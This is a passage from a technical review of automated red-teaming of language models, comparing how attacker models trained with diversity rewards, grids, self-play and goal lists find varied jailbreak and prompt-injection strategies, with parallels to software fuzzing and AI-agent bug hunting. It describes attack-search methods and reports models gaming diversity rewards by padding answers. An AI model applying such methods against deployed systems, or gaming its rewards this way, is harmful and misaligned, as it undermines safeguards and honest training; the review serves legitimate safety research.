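The reported gain of more than 400 times on Qwen is 31.28% divided by 0.07%. The ratio is so large mainly because 0.07% is almost zero, and the 31.28% figure varied a lot between runs. A better comparison is with the success rate before any repair. About 77% of the Active Attacks prompts worked on the original Qwen model and 31.28% still worked after the repair based on GFlowNet attacks, so the repair stopped roughly 60% of those that had worked. The rest exploited weaknesses that the ordinary search missed.

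The retrained copies did about as well as the original on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so some of the near-perfect blocking could come from refusing too much.

Repairing the target may also push the attacker towards exploiting the judge's mistakes. As real failures become scarce, a larger share of the remaining reward can come from harmless replies that the judge marks as harmful. One of the published successes against Qwen is an ordinary question about how to treat tetanus, which the classifier filed under a hazard category for specialized advice. Retraining the target to refuse that question would make the target worse.

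Yun and colleagues also found that embedding distance could be high even when almost all of an attacker's prompts fell into one hazard category. They therefore measured categorical distance, the chance that two random attacks belong to different categories. Active Attacks did better on this measure and covered 6 of the classifier's 11 categories, whereas the prompts printed for each earlier method all fell into one. These categories describe the subject of an attack, so a single strategy could produce attacks in several of them.

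The extra retraining added only 6% to the training time. The same procedure also strengthened attackers trained with a plain success reward or with novelty rewards, so the benefit isn't specific to GFlowNets. But each round in the main comparison both repairs the target and restarts the attacker. A restarted attacker still has the variety of the original model, which could help even if the repairs were weak.

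### Blocking the reward for known prompts

Withholding the reward for known attacks discourages the search from repeating them, and it takes fewer resources than changing the target. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) describes a technique called Defender, which blocks the reward for prompts that the search has already discovered and so forces the attacker to keep looking for others. This resembles the rule of Bubeck and colleagues, which counts each find only once.

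How well this works depends on what counts as the same prompt. If only exact copies count, the attacker can change one word and collect the reward again. A rule that blocks similar prompts prevents that but may also block a different failure on the same subject. Retraining the target avoids choosing a similarity threshold, because the retraining determines which attacks stop working.

The same paper proposes Teamplay, which trains two attackers together and rewards them for increasing the KL divergence between their output distributions. The attackers could earn this reward by each repeating a different attack, or even by wording the same strategy differently. In experiments, both of the paper's techniques made existing attackers more effective and more varied.

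### One model playing both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to act as both attacker and target. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. The target answers, and a judge labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker wins by getting a harmful answer or by getting the target to refuse a harmless request. It also earns reward for preserving the original request's intent. Each role first writes out reasoning that the other doesn't see.

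Liu and colleagues prove that if neither the attacker nor the target can improve, the target answers every prompt safely. If some prompt still produced a harmful answer, the attacker would use it, and the target could do better by refusing. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns zero. It doesn't show that the attacks will be varied, and an attacker that can no longer succeed has no incentive to choose one failed attack over another.

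Attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse by embedding distance than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also sorted the attacks into 35 tactics:

| Measure | Fixed target | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86% | Under 30% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The tactic counts are better evidence of varied strategies than the embedding result, because the attacker with a fixed target often abandoned its assigned request and returned to the same few subjects. That would lower embedding distance even without a change in tactics.

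Self-play also made the target safer. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of harmful answers on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 74% to 37%. Training the same model only as a target, on a fixed set of attacks, reduced the share to 51%.

### Why did variety last in one study but not in others?

In Tava's experiments, training the target delayed the attacker's narrowing but did not prevent it. The training may have been too weak to stop known attacks from working. Each update used at most 96 examples. By the last update, the target reliably favoured the preferred answers on the examples it had just trained on. Yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attacks still succeeded over the last four passes, compared with 51% to 67% against the target that never trained. In self-play, by contrast, the attacker's success fell as the target improved.

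Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the target alongside the attacker. The target became much safer on standard harmful requests, but the attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings, so weak training probably isn't the whole explanation.

The attackers may also have been at different stages. Tava compared attack diversity retention (ADR) at similar success rates, always measured against the untrained target:

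| Share of attacks that succeed | Mean ADR, co-trained target | Mean ADR, frozen target |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 70% or more | 0.55 | 0.51 |

At moderate success rates, the attacker with the co-trained target was clearly more varied, although the first two rows are based on only one to four checkpoints per run. The difference almost disappeared once the attackers became very successful. A stronger target might have kept Liu and colleagues' attacker at the stage where co-training still helped. The result also depends on when the runs are compared, since Tava's two runs were far apart after 12 updates but nearly level after 24.

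The two studies also measured variety differently. Tava compared attacks on the same request, which removes most differences in subject. Liu and colleagues appear to have compared attacks across requests, so an attacker that stayed on the subject it was given would look more varied. This could explain much of the 17.8% gain, but probably not the difference in tactics.

Tava's measure has a different limitation, because it records variety at one moment. An attacker that exhausted one strategy, moved to the next and never went back would look narrow at every check, even if it covered many strategies over the whole run. Active Attacks works much like this, and Yun and colleagues measured its variety across the attacks from all rounds combined.

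Sharing parameters could matter because each update to the target's role also changes the attacker, which might disrupt a repeated attack pattern before it dominates. But Liu and colleagues also ran self-play with shared parameters and no private reasoning. The target in that version resisted attacks nearly as well, giving harmful answers to 31% of the adversarial prompts compared with 27% for self-play with reasoning. Yet its attacks were the least varied of all, even less varied than those of the attacker with a fixed target. So neither shared parameters nor a well-trained target is enough to preserve variety.

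The private reasoning may have helped because the attacker could choose among different plans before writing an attack, a step Tava's setup doesn't include. Liu and colleagues didn't train a non-reasoning attacker against a fixed target, so their results can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of the moving target.

A clearer test would keep Tava's attacker and change only how much the target is trained, continuing each round until the target refused most of the latest attacks. The attacker would plan first in half of the runs. Researchers would do several runs of each kind and count the strategies found over the whole search. If the attackers still kept returning to one strategy after it stopped working, weak target training could not explain the narrowing.

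## Does dividing the search in advance make it spread?

Dividing a search in advance, by listing its parts and giving each a share of the effort, spreads the search over more of those parts. This works best when the parts match the causes of failure, which is roughly true of files of code but mostly not of topics of conversation. A trick that works everywhere can still fill every part with the same failure, and anything missing from the list gets no effort.

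### A goal and a success rule for each attack

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the search by goal. They had a language model write the goals, either by giving it a few examples and asking for 200 more or by having it turn each request in an existing collection into a goal. Each goal had its own success rule, a yes-or-no question about the target's reply. If the goal was to make the target recommend daily exercise, the question was whether the reply urged daily exercise. Another language model answered the question, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the success reward. A reliable way of getting rude replies therefore received no reward when the goal was to get a link to a particular website.

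Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to reach these goals. For each goal, the attacker writes five attacks in a row. After each one it gets a message telling it whether the attack succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, and asking for a different one. The reward is a product:

reward = success × closeness to an example attack × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

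The example attack just states the goal and rarely works, but staying similar to it keeps attacks on different goals distinct. The similarity term applies only to the first attack in a sequence, and the difference term applies only to later ones. Beutel and colleagues added the brevity term to stop the attacker from making its attacks look different by adding arbitrary text.

Under Hong and colleagues' additive reward, a new attack that failed could get a slightly higher reward than a repeated success. Multiplying the terms gives both a low reward. If the other terms are 1, an attack with a success score of 0.9 and a difference score of 0.1 gets 0.09, as does an attack with those scores reversed, while an attack that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36.

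### Why the goal comes out of the similarity measure

All the attacks in a sequence share a goal, so an attacker could most easily make its next attack look different by drifting off the subject. The list of goals already supplied variety of subject, and Beutel and colleagues wanted the difference reward to encourage variety of style. They therefore took the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch, found the directions that these span, and removed those directions from the embedding φ(*p*) of each attack *p*:

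φ_style(*p*) = φ(*p*) − φ(*p*)P

The matrix P projects an embedding onto the goal directions. The difference score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the new attack's φ_style and that of any earlier attack in the sequence, rescaled within the batch.

With full embeddings, the reward for a new subject would have been about five times the reward for a new strategy, by Song and colleagues' figures. Once the goal directions are removed, changing the subject should add little reward. Removing them also removes some differences in style, because the example attacks have a style of their own.

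### What the attackers did with their goals

The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the first task, prompt injection, each goal's own rule was the only measure of success. In the second, the attackers tried to get harmful replies, and the success reward came half from the goal's rule and half from a general classifier of harmful text. The success rates below for the second task use only the classifier. Each figure averages ten attacks per goal, on goals kept out of training, and the ± values come from three training runs.

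| Task and method | Success rate | Attack diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: no training | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Injection: goals, single attacks | 32% ± 10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Injection: goals, sequences | 42% ± 4 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Injection: goals, sequences, style reward | 35% ± 3 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| Harmful replies: no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
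| Harmful replies: success reward only | 96% ± 5 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Harmful replies: curiosity | 69% ± 42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Harmful replies: goals, single attacks | 89% ± 5 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Harmful replies: goals, sequences | 86% ± 9 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Harmful replies: goals, sequences, style reward | 79% ± 13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

On harmful replies, the full method raised style diversity from 0.05 to 0.48 but lowered success by about 17 points. The style reward and the style score use the same measure, so part of that gain was to be expected. The curiosity runs varied too much to make a good comparison. On injection, the trained attackers' differences in style diversity were within the spread between runs. The sequences had one clear effect there, in that only the attackers trained on them wrote more varied attacks as they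 went through the ten.

The attackers in the second task mostly ignored their goals. When Beutel and colleagues scored the attacks by each goal's own rule, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on single attacks and 3% for those trained on sequences. The way they combined the two halves of the reward may explain this. An attacker still earns 0.5 for a reply that sets off the classifier but misses the goal. If it can reliably set off the classifier, it gains by pursuing the goal only if its attacks would then meet both conditions more often than neither. Multiplying the halves, which Beutel and colleagues mention as an alternative, would have given replies that miss the goal no reward.

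The paper also reports tests with parts of the reward removed, with one run per version. An attacker trained with the goals' separate success rules, but no reward for staying close to the example, produced about as little variety as one trained only for success. So most of the benefit in this task came from tying each attack to a different example, and little came from the separate success rules.

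### One attack per cell

A grid can enforce the division more strictly. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search method from 2015, sorts solutions into the cells of a grid and keeps only the best one in each. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to attacks on language models. Their grid had ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, which makes 100 cells. One pass goes like this:

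1. The search picks a stored attack at random, and a destination cell, with a preference for cells whose current attack is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the destination's category and style.
3. If the new version shares too much wording with the old one, the search discards it.
4. The target answers the new attack, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current attack produced. The attack with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

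Each cell can hold only one attack, so repeating a success in an easy cell gains nothing. This also makes the success rate harder to inflate, because the rate is the share of stored attacks that work. After 2,000 passes, the rate was about 92% against two Llama models and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

An attack from one cell becomes the starting point for an attack in another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version that rewrote attacks only within their own cells and another that wrote each attack from scratch, and both did worse. But the same sharing lets one good trick spread across the whole grid. When they removed the wording filter in step 3, the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells, which raised the success rate from 92% to 99% and Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79. Someone looking only at the grid would have seen the higher success rate but not the repeated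 wording.

The filter prevents the worst of this, but it compares each new attack only with the one it came from, and only by wording. Two cells can still end up with the same strategy in different words. The search also files an attack under the style that it asked the rewriting model for, without checking that the model complied. (One of the two classifiers used for evaluation did check that the reply matched the cell's category of harm.)

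A retraining experiment gives some idea of how much a full grid leaves out. Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, then retrained the model to refuse the attacks from 12 of them. The success rate of the attacks from the other three fell from 92% to 0.3%, which suggests that the attacks in all 15 grids exploited much the same weaknesses. But when they ran the full search again on the retrained model, the new attacks had a success rate of 39%. These may have used other weaknesses, or versions of the old ones that the retraining didn't cover.

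Researchers often report coverage, which *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) defines as the share of cells that contain an attack. *T-MAP* (2026) uses a grid to search for harmful actions by AI agents. It cautions that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, so it also compares the sequences of tools the agent used under each attack. This is closer to Corso and colleagues' comparison of vehicle paths, because it measures what the target did as well as how the attacker worded the request.

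The grid's categories are fixed before the search begins, which Samvelyan and colleagues list as a limitation. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) instead groups attacks by their text during the search. This removes the need to list categories in advance, but the groups may separate attacks by subject more than by strategy.

### Returning before exploring

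An archive also keeps a search from losing earlier discoveries. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) built Go-Explore, described in *First return, then explore*, to fix two faults in agents that learn by exploring games and simulated environments.

The first fault, called detachment, is that the agent loses track of promising places. Suppose an agent with a novelty reward explores half of one corridor and then trains in another for a long time. By then it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half, and the half it has already seen no longer earns any reward that would lead it back.

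The second fault, derailment, is a failure to return to a known place. Agents usually explore by taking some random actions, which also knock them off the route back. If 5% of actions are random, an agent has only a 0.6% chance of completing a 100-step route without a random action.

Go-Explore groups similar states into cells and stores the best known route to each cell. It then repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it without exploring, explores from there, and saves any new cells. In most of the experiments, it returned by restoring a saved simulator state. *Go-Explore* (2019), the original version of the work, compares the search to lighting a house one room at a time, starting each time from a lit room.

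In one test, a simulated robot arm earned reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. Go-Explore found ways to do this for all four shelves. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained an agent that earned a novelty reward for reaching new cells, defined the same way. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore, this agent had found only a fraction of the cells and had never placed the object. Dividing the space into cells was evidently not enough without a way to return to them. Go-Explore returned to cells by restoring the simulator, which many searches can't do.

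The choice of cells made a large difference too. On the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore averaged about 44,000 points when the cells were shrunken images of the screen, and 1.7 million when they recorded the agent's room, position, level and keys. The search wastes computing time on trivial differences if the cells are too fine, and can't explore if every state falls into one cell.

Fuzzers already avoid both faults because they save their seeds and can rerun any of them exactly. A trained attacker usually has no such archive, and its policy changes with every update. Tava's attackers largely abandoned attacks that still worked about half the time, which looks a lot like detachment. Storing the attacks would be an easy remedy when each one is a single message, since the search can restart from a stored message without risking derailment.

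### One file per agent

Teams that use language-model agents to find software bugs have mostly divided the work by file. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with a model it released to selected organizations in April. Each agent gets an isolated copy of the program, its source code and a short request to find a security vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to check.

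Agents with the same instructions could easily report the same bug hundreds of times, so Anthropic asks each one to focus on a different file. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files and work down. At the end, another agent checks whether each reported bug is real and important. On the operating system OpenBSD, a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many duplicates the agents would have produced without the division.

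Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes much the same arrangement. After small supervised trials, Mozilla ran many temporary virtual machines in parallel, each searching one file for bugs. According to *mozilla firefox mythos security harness*, a set of second-hand notes, the order of the files also depends on how often agents have searched each one and how many duplicates it has produced. If so, Mozilla's system moves effort away from heavily searched files, much as AFLFast moves energy away from busy paths.

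Cloudflare combined narrow tasks with a check for gaps, according to a summary of its work in *Project Glasswing* (2026). After mapping the software, it ran about 50 agents at a time. A later stage sent neglected areas back to the queue, and another removed duplicates. Cloudflare concluded that many narrow tasks worked better than one agent with a broad task. The duplicate stage suggests that separate tasks don't fully prevent repeats, possibly because two agents can start in different files and follow the code to the same fault.

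Dividing the search by file suits bugs because a bug is usually in one place, and one repair there removes it. But some faults recur across files. According to the same notes on Mozilla's system, engineers reviewing the fixes often notice other places that need the same check, which an agent focused on one file misses.

### Duplicate reports from similar tools

Someone can assign the files within a team, but nobody does that for the independent researchers who look for bugs in the Linux kernel. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, described the result in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). The security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier, but by April 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, the list also received reports of the same bug from two different people, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

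In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools. Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that a bug had been fixed weeks earlier, according to his message in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* also relates his warning that anyone who finds a bug with AI should expect that somebody else has found it too. The kernel's *Security bugs* page now tells people to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

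Repeated reports are partly an old problem. An older version of the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page noted that many reports concerned bugs that developers had already fixed. More recently, people have begun independently finding the same unfixed bug at about the same time.

Similar tools probably aren't the only cause of the duplicates. The number of pairs of reports that could match grows with the square of the number of reports, so a roughly 20-fold increase, from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, gives about 400 times as many pairs. Duplicates would have become much more common even if every researcher had chosen where to look at random. The maintainers haven't published a duplicate rate that would separate the two effects, but matching reports on the same day suggest a shared cause, such as a new model or newly added code.

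Experiments with identical agents make the maintainers' explanation plausible. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. Over half chose one of two kinds of project, although they could talk to one another. In another test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time picked the same name for their code branch. Agents with the same model and instructions tend to make the same choices, so they need different assignments or some other way to coordinate.

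### Failures that the list doesn't separate or include

Whether dividing the search makes it spread depends on how it is divided, as the earlier example of ten failure classes and 1,000 tries shows. Suppose a tester divides the tries equally among ten topics, and the easy failure works on all of them. Within each topic, the search spends 91 of its 100 tries on the easy class and one on each of the nine hard classes. Over all ten topics, that makes 910 tries on the easy class and 10 on each hard one, which is the same lopsided plan the division was supposed to prevent.

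| How the tester divides 1,000 tries | Expected classes found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Equally among the ten classes | 6.7 |
| Equally among ten topics, with collapse inside each | 1.9 |
| Equally among the easy class and four hard ones, with five hard classes left off the list | 4.5 |

In the second plan, every topic yields about 45 successes, so a grid of topics would look full. In the third, the search finds nearly everything on the list and nothing outside it.

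A grid that keeps only the best attack in each cell can also lose the record of a failure it has already found. If two different failures fall in the same cell, the stronger one replaces the weaker. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest storing several attacks per cell, but this would help only if the search could distinguish one failure from another.

Giving agents different files to search does not make them look for different kinds of bug. The bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe are mainly errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a tool can confirm these almost perfectly. If all the agents look for the same kind of error, they could cover every file and still miss other kinds.

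Anthropic's August study compared two ways of searching open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the projects' core directories. In the other, 45 agents with identical instructions chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings.

| | Assigned agents | Coordinating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
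| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Found by both | 12 | 12 |

Roughly half of what the coordinating agents found was outside the core directories, where the assigned agents had not been told to look. Inside the core directories, Anthropic judged that the two methods found a similar number of vulnerabilities per token.

The assigned agents hadn't found everything in their assigned files either. In the core directories, the coordinating agents found around 120 vulnerabilities that the assigned agents had missed, though they used about four times as many tokens overall. But the assigned agents found nine that the coordinating agents missed. This is a single comparison, and the coordinating agents' forum may have mattered as much as their freedom to choose what to search. Because the two searches overlapped so little in what they found, a team with the budget for both would probably find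 more by running both than by spending it all on assigned files.

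## Are the added attacks new failures or rewordings?

Diversity rewards have led attackers to new strategies as well as new wordings, but few experiments show whether those strategies exploit different weaknesses in the target. Diversity scores can't show this, because an attacker model can learn to raise its score without finding anything new. Better evidence comes from repairing the target against some attacks and then checking whether the others still work, though AI researchers can do this only roughly compared with software engineers.

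Two attacks on a language model can differ at four levels:

| Level | What differs | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The phrasing | A count of shared words or word sequences |
| Topic | What the attack asks for | A comparison of the requests |
| Strategy | The general approach | Labels from someone who doesn't know which search each attack came from, and a check that the strategy helped the attack succeed |
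| Underlying weakness | The fault in the target that lets the attack work | A repair that stops one attack but not the other |

Attacks that differ at one level may not differ at the next. Tava's attackers kept varying their words while the content of their attacks converged, and an attacker can keep changing topics while using a single strategy. Only differences at the last level separate classes of failure, so they determine how many repairs a developer needs.

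### 57,000 crashes and nine bugs

In 2018, fuzzing researchers measured how many distinct bugs lay behind the crashes they found in cxxfilt, a tool that makes the encoded names in compiled C++ programs readable. They ran the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast on an old version, for 24 hours at a time, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL counted as unique. The tool's developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 successive versions and ran every crashing input on each one. If the same fix stopped two inputs from crashing the program, they had triggered the same bug.

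Nine bug fixes stopped all but about 100 of the inputs from crashing the program, which works out at more than 6,300 "unique" crashes per bug. AFL judged uniqueness separately within each run, so the overcount is larger across all the runs than a single user would see. Even so, the number of crashes in a run was at best weakly related to the number of bugs found.

Three of the nine bugs accounted for 98% of the inputs, and every run found those three. The two rarest accounted for ten and two inputs, and no run found all nine bugs.

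AFLFast found far more unique crashes than AFL on this program, a difference too large to be due to chance (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more bugs, and that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.066). Most of the extra crashes were therefore repeats of the same bugs.

To make the repairs a fair test, the researchers split one update to cxxfilt, which had fixed several bugs at once, into five separate repairs. They also added checks for memory errors, because a change to the code can stop a crash without removing the fault that caused it.

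Automatic sorting is a poor substitute for this procedure. One common method groups crashes by the call stack, the list of functions the program was in the middle of running. Using the top three functions, the researchers got 595 groups for the nine bugs, an overcount of 66 times instead of thousands. But the method also grouped different bugs together. About 16% of the stacks occurred with more than one bug, and one of the rarest bugs had no stack of its own, so someone who kept a single crash per stack could have discarded every crash from that bug. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Igor*, likewise warn that the usual methods both inflate bug counts and merge unrelated bugs. Van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues tried to approximate a real repair by changing the program automatically and grouping crashes by the effect of the change.

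The overcount is much smaller among finished bug reports. Syzbot, an automated service that fuzzes the Linux kernel, had 2,526 reports of since-fixed bugs between September 2017 and November 2020. Grouping them by patch and then checking the causes by hand gave 1,686 bugs, or 1.5 reports per bug.

### Shrinking and ranking the failures

Developers usually have to choose which failures to look at before they have fixed any bugs. Chen, Groce and colleagues studied this problem in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013), using 3,799 failing tests caused by 46 bugs in a C compiler and 2,603 caused by 28 bugs in a JavaScript engine. The fuzzers had hit some of these bugs thousands of times more often than others. The researchers knew of several compiler developers who had given up on a fuzzer that was still finding new bugs, because sorting through its output took too long.

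They first shrank each test with a tool that deletes parts of it as long as the failure still occurs, leaving little except what triggers the failure. Of the 2,501 tests that crashed the C compiler, 1,797 shrank to exact copies of other tests, so they had differed only in material unrelated to the crash. Shrinking helped much less with the 1,298 tests that made the compiler produce wrong code without crashing, exposing only 23 copies.

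The second step was to rank the remaining tests so that dissimilar ones came first. The ranking starts with one test and then repeatedly adds the test that is furthest from its nearest neighbour on the list. If six tests lay at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20 on a line, a ranking that started at 0 would continue with 20 and 10, so the top three would include one test from each cluster. A developer can also start the list with tests for known bugs, which pushes similar tests to the bottom.

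Distance here could mean a difference in the text of the tests, the compiler's error output, or the functions the compiler ran. A developer working down the ranked list would get through the JavaScript engine's bugs 4.6 times faster than in random order. For the C compiler, it would be 2.6 times faster for wrong-code bugs and 32 times faster for crashes.

This ranking closely resembles the nearest-neighbour novelty reward in DiveR-CT, but it has two advantages. The researchers used patched compilers to tell the bugs apart, so they could check their distance measures against the true causes. They also applied the ranking after the search had finished, so the fuzzer could not learn to exploit it.

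### Scoring well on diversity without new ideas

A model trained on a diversity score can learn to raise the score without giving meaningfully different answers. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on school maths problems and rewarded for both correct final answers and responses with varied embeddings. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, such as a different maths problem, which changed the embedding without changing the answer.

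They then multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the question. The model still padded its responses, now with text that was only superficially related to the question. After solving a problem about a man's lunch breaks, for example, it made up another about the same man's dog. The padding stopped only when they replaced the check of the final answer with a reward model that judged the whole response.

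They avoided the obvious diversity score, the average distance between pairs, because it has a known flaw. It can rate copies of two attacks as more diverse than ten different attacks. Suppose an attacker writes five copies of one attack and five of another, and the two attacks have embeddings that point in opposite directions. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have a cosine distance of 2 and the other 20 have a distance of 0, so the average is 1.11. Ten different attacks with embeddings all at right angles to one another would average only 1.

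Their own score uses a determinant instead:

diversity = log det(*S* + *I*)

where *S* is the table of similarities between the responses and *I* is the identity matrix. For the ten different attacks, the determinant is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the score is 6.9. For the two repeated attacks, the determinant is 11 and the score is 2.4.

They compared the scores by asking models to recommend a city to visit, 100 times each:

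| Training | Cities recommended | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo 97 |
| Quality and average distance | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 |
| Quality and determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 |

The determinant produced the longest list of cities, but three of them made up 86 of the 100 answers. It couldn't prevent the padding in the maths task, because adding irrelevant text changes an embedding.

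Another safeguard is to reward diversity only in successful outputs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths problems in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. When they rewarded diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, the responses became far longer and accuracy dropped sharply. A length penalty kept the responses short, but accuracy was still poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct responses avoided both problems, though they also capped the diversity reward and reduced its weight during training, which may have helped. Restricting the reward to correct responses wouldn't on its own have stopped the padding that Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues saw, because the padded answers were correct.

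Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that attackers trained for prompt injection also gamed their diversity rewards.

### Removing the topic first

A diversity reward should at least respond more to strategy than to topic, but ordinary embeddings respond more to topic. In Song and colleagues' comparison, changing only the strategy lowered the mean similarity between attacks from 0.717 to 0.649, while changing only the topic lowered it to 0.347, a drop 5.4 times as large. With the other combinations of strategy list and embedding model, the ratio was between 2.3 and 3.2.

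Their method, CoFiBreak, therefore erases the topic before it compares attacks, much as Beutel and colleagues' style reward does. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, one for topic and one for strategy:

| Attack | Embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to A with the topic erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | | |
| B: same topic, new strategy | (3, −1) | 0.8 | −1 |
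| C: new topic, same strategy | (−3, 1) | −0.8 | 1 |

C looks like the new idea before the erasure, and B does afterwards. Real embeddings don't have separate coordinates for topic and strategy, so Song and colleagues calculate a transformation after which no linear classifier can tell which request an attack was for. They first fitted it on 104 requests, so it removes at most 103 of the embedding's 3,072 dimensions. Traces of the topic that a linear classifier can't detect can remain.

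During training, an attack earns up to three diversity rewards on top of its reward for success:

- a strategy reward for using strategies that are uncommon in its GRPO group
- an embedding reward for being far from its nearest neighbour in the group, after the erasure
- a similar reward for being far from the 16 nearest attacks in recent training steps

For the strategy reward, a language model labels each message in the attack with any of seven broad strategies. If *p*ₖ is the share of strategy *k* in this attack and *q*ₖ is its average share in the group, the reward is

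−Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ + 0.3 × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Suppose one strategy makes up 80% of the group's total and another makes up 20%. An attack that uses only the common one gets 0.22, an attack that uses only the rare one gets 1.61, and an even mixture gets 0.71.

An attack whose success score is below 0.45 out of 1 gets no diversity reward, so being unusual can't make up for failing, as it could under Hong and colleagues' additive reward.

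Song and colleagues removed parts of the reward in turn and tested each version with five attacks on each of 30 requests:

| Version | Single attempts that succeed | Average distance between attacks on a request |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| Without the strategy reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| Without the embedding rewards | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Without erasing the topic | 70.7% | 0.220 |
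| Diversity rewards for all attacks, whatever their success score | 41.3% | 0.321 |

The clearest result is in the last row, where the attacks found without the threshold were the most varied but succeeded far less often, much as Hu and colleagues found in maths. The other differences in success are small for a sample of 150 attacks. For instance, the first two rows differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, even if every attack counts as independent.

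These ablations also can't show whether the strategy reward added strategies, because they report only distances between embeddings, which change little when the strategy changes. The table would be more useful with a column for the number of strategies.

The ranking of attackers depends heavily on whether the topic is still in the embedding. On 520 requests, CoFiBreak ranked behind four of nine other methods when the comparison used ordinary embeddings across all the requests, but first when the topic was erased. The topic-erased comparison is more relevant to strategy. However, it is close to what CoFiBreak trained on, although the comparison used a different embedding model.

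### More strategies on an independent list

Song and colleagues therefore also counted strategies, using a list of 397 that was not used in the training reward. They looked for these strategies in attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which the attacker had trained on. For each message, software picked the 20 strategies on the list most similar to it, and a language model chose which of them applied. The model had to quote the words that justified each choice.

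An attacker with 200 successes would collect more labels than one with 50, even if the two were equally varied. To allow for this, Song and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to compare numbers of species. They put each attacker's successes in random order, counted the distinct strategies after each one, and averaged the counts over 80 orderings. At equal numbers of successes on GPT-5-mini, CoFiBreak had used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA, a strong attacker trained only for success. The ratio was 1.6 on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

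This is good evidence of a wider search. The attacker trained on seven broad categories, so it couldn't have learned to satisfy the 397-entry list directly, and the comparison doesn't favour whichever attacker succeeded more often. The labels also seem to reflect differences between the targets. Song and colleagues sent the same attacks to all three, but the most common strategies among the successes differed between targets. If the labels had been unrelated to why attacks worked, the three lists should have looked much the same.

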